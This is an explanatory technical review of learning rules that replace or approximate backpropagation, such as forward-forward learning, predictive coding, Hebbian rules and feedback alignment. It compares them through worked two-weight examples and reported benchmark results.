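Greedy InfoMax trains a network in separate modules, without labels. In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) split a 50-layer network into three modules. Each module encodes patches of an image and learns to distinguish the patch that lies below a given one from patches taken from elsewhere. A linear classifier on the final features reached 81.9% accuracy on the STL-10 image set, against 80.5% for a closely related objective trained end to end. Greedy training with labels reached only 65.2%, so how well local training works depends heavily on the local objective.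 But the modules were large and each was trained internally by backpropagation, so learning was much less local than in forward-forward learning.

*NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) goes further and removes the forward pass between blocks during training. It borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each class has a code, which is a list of numbers. A block receives the image and a noisy copy of the correct code, and learns to predict the clean code. The noisy copies come directly from the label, so no block has to wait for another. At prediction time, the first block starts from pure noise, and each block moves the result towards the code it predicts. Without the usual cropping and flipping of images to enlarge the training set, NoProp with ten blocks scored 79.3% on CIFAR-10, and backpropagation in a network of similar structure scored 79.9%.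 On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, both scored about 46%. Each block has several layers and is trained internally with ordinary gradients. Li and colleagues argue that NoProp doesn't learn representations that build on one another across blocks, because the designer fixes in advance what passes between them.

### Why forward-forward learning falls behind

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) proposes two reasons for the gap between forward-forward learning and backpropagation. It analyses a scaled residual network, in which each of L layers adds 1/L times its output to its input.

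One reason is that the layers train at the same time. If only one layer trains, its loss falls at a steady percentage rate towards the lowest value it can reach nearby. But when every layer updates at once, each step in one layer changes the inputs of the next, which then has to fit data that keep shifting. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss, meaning how far the layers' losses are on average above their minimums. After k steps with step size η,

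excess ≤ (1 − ημ/2)^k × (initial excess) + constant

where μ measures how steep the losses are. The first term vanishes with time and the second doesn't. The constant grows with the amount by which layers amplify changes in their inputs.

This is only an upper limit, so it allows an error floor but doesn't prove there is one, and Wu and colleagues say the question is open. The proof also assumes the weights stay near their starting values, which is most plausible in very wide networks that barely change their features. As evidence for a floor, the researchers trained networks of 2 to 16 layers to separate two clusters of points. The loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then its decline slowed at a level that depended on depth. However, the step size had shrunk about twentyfold by then, which would slow training even without a floor.

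Letting a module's inputs change during training, as the modules before it learn, can even improve accuracy on new data. When Löwe and colleagues trained their three modules one after another, so that each had fixed inputs, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.8%. The later modules started with a lower loss but overfitted more.

The second proposed reason is that inputs become harder to tell apart with depth. Wu and colleagues study a table of similarities between every pair of inputs, as measured by a layer's activities. If every entry is 1, the layer responds to all inputs in the same way, and the table has rank one. They prove that the table approaches this state exponentially with depth if it is already close, the layers contract differences on average, and each layer's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution.

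The theorem doesn't show that forward-forward training causes the collapse, because trained weights are not independent draws and the theorem doesn't involve goodness. The argument is that only backpropagation would correct the collapse. If two inputs that need different answers get similar representations in a middle layer, the final loss rises, and backpropagation sends back a different error signal for each input, which pushes the representations apart. A forward-forward layer gets no such signal. It is also somewhat unclear which networks the theorem covers. Wu and colleagues state it for scaled residual networks in the main text, but in an appendix they describe it as derived for fully connected networks and leave residual networks to future work.

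In their most informative experiment, which doesn't rely on either theorem, they kept the goodness objective in a 12-layer image network and varied the size of the blocks within which gradients could flow. They also measured the effective rank of the error signals, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the training examples push a layer.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Best test accuracy | Effective rank |
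|---|---|---|
| Goodness, 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| Goodness, 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| Goodness, 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| Goodness, 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| Goodness, 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| Goodness, 1 block of 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary classification loss, backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

The network with a single block of 12 layers uses backpropagation throughout, but with a goodness loss. Letting gradients cross layers recovers about 26 of the 33 points of accuracy between strict forward-forward learning and ordinary training, and the change of objective accounts for much of the rest. This split is approximate because larger blocks also mean fewer separate losses and optimizers. Effective rank explains only part of the pattern, since accuracy rose by 14 points between blocks of two and blocks of four while effective rank hardly changed. In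 another test, the researchers altered each update to push equally in all directions, which raised forward-forward accuracy in a three-layer network from 47% to 58%, still 21 points behind backpropagation.

The size of the gap varies widely with the set-up. Elsewhere in the paper, a three-layer network with the same numbers of filters reached 74% with forward-forward learning, 2 points below backpropagation. Depth doesn't always widen the gap. On CIFAR-100, under the stronger of two training recipes, the best method with a local objective was 11.3 points behind backpropagation at 18 layers and 7.8 points behind at 108. Goodness-based methods do worse. In *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025) also found that layer accuracy fell with depth in a forward-forward image network, and their improved version reached 26% on ImageNet.

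Wu and colleagues also trained small language models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. As the models grew from 7 million to 124 million weights, perplexity fell from 138 to 28 with backpropagation, from 166 to 42 with a classifier at each layer, and from 516 to 258 with forward-forward learning. Forward-forward learning did not improve between 51 million and 124 million weights, where its perplexity went from 256 to 258.

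### What changes in the trained network

Forward-forward learning doesn't minimize any single loss when all layers train at once, as Wu and colleagues note. If the updates of two layers both followed the gradient of one loss, a change in the second layer's weights would affect the first layer's gradient exactly as much as the reverse, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. But the second layer's gradient depends on the first layer's weights through its input, while the first layer's gradient doesn't depend on the second layer's weights. Theorems about gradient descent on one loss, such as the conservation law for the two-weight network, therefore don't apply to the network as a whole.

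That conclusion doesn't extend to every layer-by-layer method. Belilovsky and colleagues' method minimizes a series of losses, each with fixed inputs. In NoProp, the block losses add up to a bound on an ordinary classification loss. If the class codes are fixed, each block's term contains only that block's weights, so training the blocks separately is the same as gradient descent on the sum.

By design, later layers have no influence on what earlier ones learn. Wang and colleagues found that in networks with local classifiers, early modules discarded information that later ones could have used. It is reasonable to infer that forward-forward layers do the same. The block experiment is consistent with this, but it didn't measure what information each layer kept. The features that forward-forward layers learn may still partly resemble those learned by backpropagation. Krutsylo successfully used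 a forward-forward variant to fine-tune networks trained with backpropagation, which suggests that the two methods can work with similar features.

Label information also reaches every layer directly in the supervised version. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* points out that positive and negative examples differ only in their labels, so training pushes each layer to ignore features unrelated to the label. In *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, Tosato, Basile and colleagues found small groups of neurons that respond to particular categories. Someone interpreting such a network would be looking at activity that represents an image together with the proposed label written into it, so with ten possible labels, the same photograph can produce ten different internal patterns. This follows from the design, but these experiments don't test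 it.

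## Predictive coding and other methods that settle activities before changing weights

Predictive coding, like forward-forward learning, changes each weight using only information from adjacent layers. Unlike forward-forward learning, it lets the correct answer influence every layer before any weight changes. The network's activities first shift to values that suit both the input and the correct answer, and the weights then change so that the network produces those activities more readily next time. The method grew out of a theory of how the cortex works.

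### The energy, the settling phase and the update

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activities of the next. For a network without activation functions, the energy is the sum of the squared prediction errors:

F = ½ Σₗ |xₗ − Wₗxₗ₋₁|²

where xₗ is the list of activities in layer l and Wₗ holds the weights leading into it. Training on one example has three steps.

1. Fix the first layer at the input and the last layer at the target.
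2. Let the activities in between change in small steps that lower F until they settle. Each neuron moves towards the value that the previous layer predicts for it, and also towards values that would improve its own predictions of the next layer.
3. Change each weight by the learning rate times the prediction error at the receiving neuron times the activity of the sending neuron.

To use the trained network, one fixes only the input. The activities then settle to the values an ordinary forward pass would produce, so a predictive coding network computes the same function as a standard network with the same weights.

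In the two-weight network from earlier, with w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2, input 1 and target 2, the only free activity is that of the middle neuron, h:

F = ½(h − w1·x)² + ½(target − w2·h)²

1. The slope of F with respect to h is (h − 0.5) − 2(2 − 2h), which is zero at h = 0.9.
2. The prediction errors are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 at the middle neuron and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at the output.
3. Before multiplication by the learning rate, the updates are 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for w1 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for w2.

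Backpropagation gives updates of 2 for w1 and 0.5 for w2, a ratio of 4. The ratio under predictive coding is 2.2, so changing the learning rate would not make the two methods agree.

### When the update matches backpropagation

The updates differ because the target pulls h away from its forward-pass value. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) showed that predictive coding approximates backpropagation with local updates when the input influences the activities much more than the target does. In the example, multiplying the output's term in F by 0.01 weakens the target's influence, and multiplying the updates by 100 compensates for the smaller term. The middle neuron then settles at 0.519 instead of 0.9, and the updates become 1.92 and 0.499.

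*Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (Innocenti, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists later results of this kind. One variant holds the predictions at their forward-pass values while the errors settle, which extends the approximation to convolutional and recurrent networks. Another gets the exact gradient by updating each layer at a particular moment. In the example, h starts at 0.5 and the output error is 1, so updating w2 immediately gives 0.5. One full-size settling step then produces an error of 2 at the middle neuron, and updating w1 at that moment gives 2. None of these variants can run faster than backpropagation.

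Equilibrium propagation also approaches the gradient as the target's influence weakens. It compares a freely settled state with one nudged toward the target. Each weight's update is the difference between what the two states imply for that weight, divided by the strength of the nudge, β. With the predictive coding energy and β = 0.01, the updates in the example are 1.90 and 0.49, and they approach 2 and 0.5 as β shrinks. A very strong nudge holds the output at the target, as in ordinary predictive coding, and the updates then follow a different direction from the gradient of the loss. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) combines the two methods.

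Predictive coding can also approach backpropagation without a weak nudge if the network is wide enough. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) prove this in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* for linear networks whose weights and learning rates scale with size so that outputs stay stable and features still change during training. The relative difference between the predictive coding and backpropagation gradients is then of the order of depth divided by width. Large language models are usually at least ten times wider than they are deep.

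The researchers also found close agreement in nonlinear networks, including a ten-layer convolutional network on ImageNet and a 12-block transformer on Shakespeare's text. But they trained for only 100 steps, and the deepest models needed up to 100,000 settling steps to converge. Most predictive coding networks instead use a standard scaling. With that scaling, the two gradients can stay different as width grows, but the outputs become unstable.

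### Prospective configuration

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that the shift in activities is an advantage, though researchers long treated it as an unwanted side effect. Under the principle they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the activities it should have after learning, then changes its weights to produce them.

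In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, because its ear is injured. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell. In the model, one input neuron feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds two outputs, and all weights are 1. The target is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron, which both outputs share, so the expected smell weakens too. In predictive coding, the hidden activity first settles from 1 to 2/3. That produces a positive error at the smell neuron, and the weight leading there rises to compensate. One update with a learning rate of 0.2 gives these outputs:

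| Method | Sound (target 0) | Smell (target 1) | Target alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Predictive coding | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Song and colleagues measure interference by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the output and the change that would lead straight to the target. A value of 1 means no interference. In this example, predictive coding changes the output less than backpropagation does, but more directly toward the target. For each unit by which the sound output falls, the smell output falls by 0.17, compared with 0.56 under backpropagation.

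Song and colleagues compared predictive coding with backpropagation on several tasks that resemble learning in animals. Most of the tests used four-layer networks with 32 neurons in each hidden layer to classify Fashion-MNIST images. The networks learned from one image at a time, from few images per class, from two sets of classes in alternation, or from labels that changed meaning every 64 passes through the data. They also tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole. Predictive coding did better in all these settings, with learning rates tuned separately for each method. It also reproduced results from human experiments that backpropagation did not, including one in which people who lost a bet on one option raised their estimate of the other.

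Song and colleagues explain that they used small networks because large ones exceed 95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST whatever the learning rule, so they can't be used to compare rules. The results support an advantage when capacity or data are limited, but provide little evidence about large models.

Other researchers have had worse results with predictive coding, even on small data sets. *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection* (O'Shea and Rajendran, 2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST for predictive coding and 88.4% for backpropagation. For detecting heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart, the figures were 64.2% and 94.9%. With only a few training images per class, models trained with predictive coding made no useful predictions. O'Shea and Rajendran used predictive coding as a baseline for their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully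 than Song and colleagues did, but its advantage with little data clearly depends on the set-up.

### Why settling reduces interference

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, explain the straighter steps for linear networks. Let r be the output error, the target minus the prediction. Under backpropagation, a small update changes the prediction by a sum over layers:

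change = Σₗ cₗMₗr

where cₗ is a number that depends on the activities entering layer l, and Mₗ is a matrix built from the weights after that layer. These matrices turn the change away from the direction of r. Settling multiplies the error by the inverse of S, the sum of all the Mₗ, before the weights change. If the cₗ were equal across layers, the inverse would cancel the distortion completely and the prediction would move straight towards the target.

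In the bear's network, the factor is 1 for the first layer and 2/3 for the second, so making the output weights learn 1.5 times as fast would remove the remaining interference for small steps. Oliviers and colleagues prove that such a correction always works for a single example in a linear network. Batches cause further interference between examples, and removing it requires a more elaborate correction that isn't local.

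The theory predicts that predictive coding helps most in deep or narrow networks and in networks whose earlier training has made some directions in the weights much stronger than others. Alignment was close to 1 in networks of up to eight hidden layers when the starting weights kept activity steady across layers, but it got considerably worse with depth when common starting weights were used. Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for the way weights jointly affect the output, also has perfect alignment, so predictive coding partly approximates it.

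Target propagation, a related way to get straighter steps, passes the desired output backwards through approximate inverses of the layers. Each layer then learns to produce the resulting target. In the two-weight network, the inverse of w2 = 2 turns the output target of 2 into a target of 1 for the middle neuron. Predictive coding settles at 0.9, a weighted average of that target and the forward pass's value of 0.5. Under certain conditions, target propagation has an alignment of exactly 1. High alignment doesn't necessarily bring high accuracy, since O'Shea and Rajendran measured only 79.3% on Fashion-MNIST for a common version of target propagation.

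### The objective after settling

Predictive coding has its own implicit bias because it descends the energy that remains after settling instead of the loss. Innocenti, Singh and colleagues derive this settled energy for linear networks. In the two-weight case, it is the loss divided by 1 + w2², which is 0.5/5 = 0.1 at the start. Training can lower it by reducing the error or by raising the divisor. The error contributes 0.10 of the 0.18 update to w2, and the divisor contributes 0.08. With very small steps, training ends near (0.92, 2.18), whereas descending the loss ends near (0.93, 2.15). The difference w2² − w1² rises from 3.75 to about 3.92 instead of staying constant.

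The effect is larger near saddle points, where every slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. If all the weights of a deep network are near zero, the loss is almost flat and gradient descent can stall. In a chain of three weights, all 0.01, with input 1 and target 2, backpropagation's update for the last weight is about 0.0002 and predictive coding's is about 0.04. Innocenti, Singh and colleagues prove that the settled energy of a linear network of any depth curves downwards at the saddle point where all weights are zero. In experiments with nonlinear networks that started near zero, predictive coding escaped much faster than backpropagation at the same learning rate.

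Gradient descent from very small weights tends to move from one saddle to the next, reaching solutions of increasing rank, which is one source of its bias towards low rank. Predictive coding networks also showed a second plateau after escaping the first saddle, so they may go through similar stages. Whether escaping saddles faster weakens this bias is an open question.

Earlier work described settling as a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. *Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method* (2023) compares it to trust-region methods, which choose the best step within a region where their approximation of the loss is reliable. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) says that settling shifts backpropagation's gradient towards such a step. The region is set by the Fisher information, which measures how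 sensitive the model's predictions are. Innocenti, Singh and colleagues consider this description too weak, because settling makes it possible to escape even saddles with no second-order curvature.

Claims that predictive coding always learns faster than backpropagation may have been overstated, because optimizers such as Adam and connections that skip layers already help with flat saddles. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz add that the speed-up is clearest in networks that are deeper than they are wide, but that training these networks becomes unstable as depth or width grows. *μPC* (2025) stabilizes training beyond 100 layers with a scaling borrowed from backpropagation.

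### Learning from changes in activity over time

O'Reilly (2026) argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that the brain gets an error signal from the difference between two successive states of activity. In the first state, the network predicts what will happen next. In the second, the actual outcome arrives and spreads back through two-way connections. The change in each neuron's activity approximates the error that backpropagation would send it, so the network doesn't need separate error neurons.

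O'Reilly proposes that this happens about five times a second in loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Many weak connections carry the prediction to the thalamus, and a few strong ones deliver the outcome in bursts. At each synapse, two enzymes respond to the same calcium signal. If the one that strengthens the synapse responds faster than the one that weakens it, rising activity strengthens the connection and falling activity weakens it.

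The main new evidence is an experiment by Jang and colleagues on connected neurons in a laboratory preparation. They stimulated both neurons at 25 or 50 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or the other rate for another 100 milliseconds. After ten repetitions, the connection had strengthened if the rate rose from 25 to 50, weakened if it fell from 50 to 25, and shown no net change if it stayed constant. Under a simple Hebbian rule, the connection would have strengthened most at a constant 50, where the neurons were most active together.

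O'Reilly concludes that this is the only theory that explains cortical learning at the levels of computation, circuits and chemistry. The experiment supports the proposed rule for single synapses, but it doesn't show that errors reach the right synapses across many layers of cortex. The relative speed of the two enzymes is still an assumption. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a rival model that does use error neurons and addresses many of the same biological objections. O'Reilly argues that there is little evidence for the strict separation of pathways that such models need.

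The theory's link to backpropagation is also disputed. O'Reilly argues that the theory is computationally powerful because backpropagation succeeds in large language models and GeneRec, a 1996 algorithm, approximates backpropagation. Song and colleagues class GeneRec among the networks that follow prospective configuration when their activities shift substantially. If they are right, the success of backpropagation is weaker evidence for O'Reilly's theory, because the brain's updates could point in a different direction from backpropagation's.

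### Which claims about gradient descent carry over

Claims based on a network's architecture should also hold when predictive coding replaces backpropagation. The same weights compute the same function under both methods, and zero energy implies zero loss, so if a network can fit the data perfectly, the set of weights that do so is the same for both.

Claims about the path of training carry over fully only where the gradients match exactly. They should hold approximately in wide networks with suitable scaling, but small differences could add up over a long run, and a comparison over 100 steps can't rule that out.

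Outside these limits, fully settled predictive coding is still gradient descent on a single objective, unlike forward-forward learning. Once the activities have settled, small changes in them no longer affect the energy, so the local weight updates together follow the exact gradient of the settled energy. Results that hold for any smooth objective, such as the implicit penalty on large gradients, therefore apply with the settled energy in place of the loss.

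Results about balanced layers don't carry over to predictive coding, and the difference is greatest when the data can't be fitted. Suppose the two-weight network is trained on two examples, both with input 1, whose targets are 1 and 3. The loss is lowest when w1·w2 = 2, where it is 0.5 on each example, and gradient descent on the loss stops there. The settled energy on each example is then 0.5/(1 + w2²), which falls as w2 grows, so predictive coding keeps raising w2 and lowering w1 while the function stays the same.

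In practice, networks often don't settle fully, because each settling step takes computing time. On simple data sets, about as many steps as the network has layers can be enough for good accuracy. When settling stops early, the updates are no longer the exact gradient of the settled energy, and usually not of the loss either, so neither set of theorems strictly applies.

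## Hebbian learning and random feedback

Hebbian learning updates a weight using the receiving neuron's activity where predictive coding uses the prediction error, so the correct answer plays no part in the update. Random feedback keeps the error but sends it backwards through fixed random weights.

### Hebb's rule and the principal component

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. The usual formula is

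Δw = η · pre · post

where η is the learning rate and pre and post are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons.

The Hebbian rule is unstable. Take one neuron with weights a and b, inputs p and q, and output y = a·p + b·q. Each update adds η·y·p to a and η·y·q to b, which raises a² + b² by 2ηy² plus a smaller positive term. No input can make this change negative. Larger weights also produce larger outputs and therefore larger updates, so the weights grow exponentially.

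Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, rescaled the weights to length one after every update. For a small η, a Hebbian update multiplies the length by about 1 + ηy². Dividing by this gives Oja's rule, in which x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights:

Δw = η · y · (x − y·w)

The new term is a decay that strengthens with the neuron's response, and it keeps the length close to one without any explicit rescaling.

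Suppose p and q each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their product averages 0.6. Leaving out the factor η, the Hebbian part of the update changes a at an average rate of a + 0.6b and b at 0.6a + b. The sum a + b grows at a rate of 1.6 times its size, and the difference a − b at 0.4 times its size. The decay shrinks both in the same proportion, so the difference becomes negligible next to the sum, and the weights end at a = b ≈ 0.71 (or both at −0.71, if the sum started negative). These weights point along the first principal component of the data, the direction in which the inputs vary most. Oja gives the same result for any number of inputs, provided that one direction has more variance than any other.

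This implicit bias can be derived exactly. The formula has no variance term, yet the data completely determine the final weights, apart from their sign. For weights of length one, the average update is also gradient ascent on the variance of the output, so Oja's rule changes the objective to one that can conflict with a task. If the task were to predict p − q, the neuron would still learn p + q, which is uncorrelated with p − q in this example and therefore useless for predicting it linearly.

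### Competition between neurons

If every neuron in a layer followed Oja's rule separately, they would all learn the same component. Competition makes them learn different things. *SoftHebb* (2021) uses a soft competition in which each neuron gets a share of the layer's activity that depends on its summed input u:

share of neuron k = e^(uₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ)

With τ = 1, two neurons with sums of 2 and 1 get shares of 0.73 and 0.27. Each weight changes by η · share · (input − u·w), which resembles Oja's rule but gives most of the learning to the neurons that respond most strongly. The paper proves that such a layer learns a probabilistic model of the hidden causes of its inputs, without labels.

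In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) stacked several SoftHebb layers. They reversed the update for every neuron except the most active one, trained each layer in a single pass over the images, and froze it before training the next. Only a linear classifier on top used labels. The method reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10, against 84.0% for a four-layer network trained with backpropagation, and 27.3% on ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with depth, which earlier Hebbian methods had mostly failed to achieve. Part of the performance came from the architecture, in which the layers were convolutional and each had four times as many neurons as the one before. With a single fully connected hidden layer, the scores were 43.9% for SoftHebb and 55.7% for backpropagation.

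### Spike timing as a self-supervised gradient

Real neurons communicate in brief spikes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed.

Andrews (2026), in *Local Synaptic Rules Can Implement a SIGReg Gradient Without Backpropagation*, links the strengthening half of STDP to self-supervised learning, which trains networks on unlabelled data. Let h, between 0 and 1, be a neuron's activity now, and h′ its activity at the next moment. Andrews writes the strengthening rule as

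Δw = h(1 − h) · x · h′

where h(1 − h) is the slope of the activation function. Now consider the score h·h′, which is high when the neuron responds to two successive inputs. If h′ counts as fixed, the slope of this score with respect to w is exactly the expression above. The rule therefore performs gradient ascent on a measure of agreement between successive moments.

A neuron could maximize that score by firing all the time. Andrews prevents this with a version of homeostatic plasticity, the process that regulates a neuron's long-run firing rate. This version pushes fixed random combinations of the layer's activities to vary by a set amount and to be uncorrelated with one another. Together, the two rules give the exact gradient of a simplified form of SIGReg, a recent self-supervised objective.

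Andrews acknowledges that the match holds by construction, because each rule, once written down, only needs to be differentiated. The homeostatic signal also depends on averages over many neurons and inputs, so it is "local" only in a loose sense. In the main experiment, a two-layer network saw MNIST digits in runs of the same class, and a linear classifier then reached 87.3% on its features. Accuracy fell to 18.5% without homeostasis but only to 86.5% with the digits in random order, so the result depended almost entirely on homeostasis, and timing added less than a point. A linear classifier on the raw pixels scored 92.5%. Adding a third layer lowered accuracy to 84.7%, probably because the second had already removed the correlations that a third could learn from.

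### Reward as a third factor

Three-factor rules multiply Hebb's product by a signal M that many synapses share, such as the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

Δw = η · M · pre · post

Reward often arrives late, so each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent joint activity, and M turns that record into a lasting change. Dopamine is a candidate for M in the brain. Etter considers such a global signal unlikely to be the main source of credit assignment, but it could switch synaptic changes on and set their sign. As a single number, however, it can't distinguish the neurons that helped from those that just happened to be active.

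### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment gives each neuron an error signal of its own. It uses backpropagation's formula for δ but replaces each forward weight wₖᵢ with a fixed random number bᵢₖ:

δᵢ = φ′(zᵢ) · Σₖ bᵢₖ δₖ

Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland proposed in 2016, sends the output errors straight to each hidden layer through separate random weights, so all the layers can update in parallel. The last layer still gets its exact gradient.

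Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, first described the method in a preprint of a paper they published in 2016. They point out that the random signal only has to lie within 90° of backpropagation's signal, on average, to push the network in a useful direction. At first the angle is about 90°, and then learning itself reduces it:

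1. The error travels through the random weights and changes the first layer, so that the hidden activities shift in the direction of the random signal.
2. The update for the output weights is the output error times the hidden activities. Those activities now contain the random signal, so each forward weight grows towards the matching feedback weight.
3. The same random weights then deliver a signal closer to the one backpropagation would send.

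On MNIST, feedback alignment had a test error of 2.1%, against 2.4% for backpropagation. In a small linear network it learned as fast as backpropagation, while a reward-based method that perturbs neurons at random was much slower. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, plain feedback alignment reaches only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a larger problem, although methods that also train the feedback weights come within about one percentage point of backpropagation.

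### The two-weight network with feedback weight −1

Suppose the error in the two-weight network travels back through a feedback weight of −1 instead of through w2, which starts at 2. The signal then has the wrong sign at first. With e again standing for target − y, w1 now changes at the rate −e and w2 at the rate e·w1, as before. Every small change in w2 is therefore −w1 times the change in w1, and w2 + w1²/2 stays constant at 2.125. The weights take this path:

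| w1 | w2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2.125 | 0 | 2 |
| −1.19 | 1.42 | −1.69 | 6.8 |
| −2.06 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −2.43 | −0.82 | 2 | 0 |

The loss first rises more than thirteenfold. But once w1 is negative, the update for w2 is negative too, and w2 falls until it has the same sign as the feedback weight. From then on, both updates reduce the loss.

Training ends with weights near (−2.43, −0.82), whereas backpropagation ends near (0.93, 2.15). With a feedback weight of +1, training would end near (0.88, 2.26). All three pairs compute y = 2x. *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks* (Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2021) proves that a network of this kind reaches a perfect fit from any starting weights, and that the feedback weight helps determine which of the infinitely many fitting pairs it reaches. In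 a larger network, solutions that fit the training data can compute different functions, so which solution training reaches may or may not change behaviour on new inputs.

Like forward-forward learning, feedback alignment doesn't descend any single loss, because the weights don't affect each other's updates equally. At the start, the effect of w2 on the update of w1 is 0.5, while the effect of w1 on the update of w2 is 0. So results that hold for any smooth objective don't apply to feedback alignment.

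### How the feedback selects among solutions

Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020), in *Align, then memorise*, studied this selection in larger networks. They began with two-layer networks that learn to imitate another network of the same kind, so the researchers knew the perfect solutions in advance. With a sigmoidal activation function, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so there are several perfect solutions. Backpropagation reaches one of them, depending on the starting weights. Direct feedback alignment first turns the output weights towards the feedback weights, then gives up some of that alignment to fit the data, and ends at the perfect solution that agrees best with the feedback.

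ReLU neurons don't have this symmetry, so the signs of the feedback weights matter more. If the target network has two neurons with positive output weights, the learner needs at least two positive feedback weights. With random signs, a learner with three neurons has enough positive weights half the time, and one with eight has enough about 96% of the time. Spare neurons therefore make success likely without adjusting the feedback.

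The researchers then trained four-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They compared the final weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was at most 0.01 for networks trained with backpropagation, but 0.5 to 1 for networks trained with the same random feedback. The feedback matrices thus steer training towards one region of weight space. However, two networks trained with backpropagation can have very different weights and still behave alike, for instance if they have the same neurons in a different order.

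The theory also explains why convolutional networks align badly with random feedback. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and weights shared this way can't match arbitrary feedback.

### Narrow updates and low rank

Refinetti and colleagues show that in a linear network whose weights start at zero, direct feedback alignment builds each middle weight matrix by combining the random feedback with a small matrix that has one row and one column per output. With ten classes, the rank of each middle weight matrix can't exceed ten, however wide the layer is.

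Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, measured a similar narrowing in networks with four convolutional layers. During training on CIFAR-10, backpropagation's updates had an effective rank close to 100, the maximum the measurement allowed, while those of feedback alignment ended at 12. The final features under feedback alignment also used fewer independent directions. Only the upper layers aligned with their feedback.

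One test of whether narrow updates cause the poor accuracy used Muon, an optimizer that gives all the directions in an update equal strength. Accuracy rose from 59.5% with AdamW to 69.5%, and alignment improved. Limiting each update to two or five directions badly damaged feedback alignment but hardly affected backpropagation. The low rank here therefore seems to come from a failure to explore, and is not the helpful simplicity that some researchers credit to gradient descent.

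The order in which a network learns can also change. Gradient descent from small weights tends to learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Girotti and colleagues prove that feedback alignment can learn the weakest patterns first from certain starting weights, though such weights are uncommon and starting at zero avoids the problem. Feedback alignment can start at zero because its update to the first layer doesn't depend on the later layers' weights, whereas gradient descent would stay there.

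Alignment isn't always necessary to fit the training data. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) finds that alignment may disappear as networks get wider, unless training includes regularization, and *How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) describes a proof that very wide networks can still fit the data perfectly. They can do this with almost no change to their hidden features, because the last layer always gets its exact gradient and can fit the data alone.

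### Features that follow the input or the task

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, used one theory to compare Hebbian learning and random feedback in wide networks whose features change during training. They tracked which inputs a network treats as similar and how well those similarities match the targets. In a two-layer example, feedback alignment started with the worst match but ended with a better one than gradient descent. Under a Hebbian rule, the hidden features followed the statistics of the inputs, and most of the learning about the task happened in the last layer.

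Their Hebbian rule did use some information about the task, because it weighted each example by its squared error. But the squared error is never negative, so it could only determine how much an example counted, not whether a connection should grow or shrink. A three-factor rule with a signed reward might behave differently.

Unsupervised Hebbian layers would learn the same features from a set of photographs whether the labels were for the animal or the weather, because the labels would affect only the classifier on top. Random feedback uses the task's loss to train every layer, although the updates don't follow the exact gradient. In the earlier example, a two-layer linear network with random feedback could learn to predict p − q, which Oja's neuron discards.

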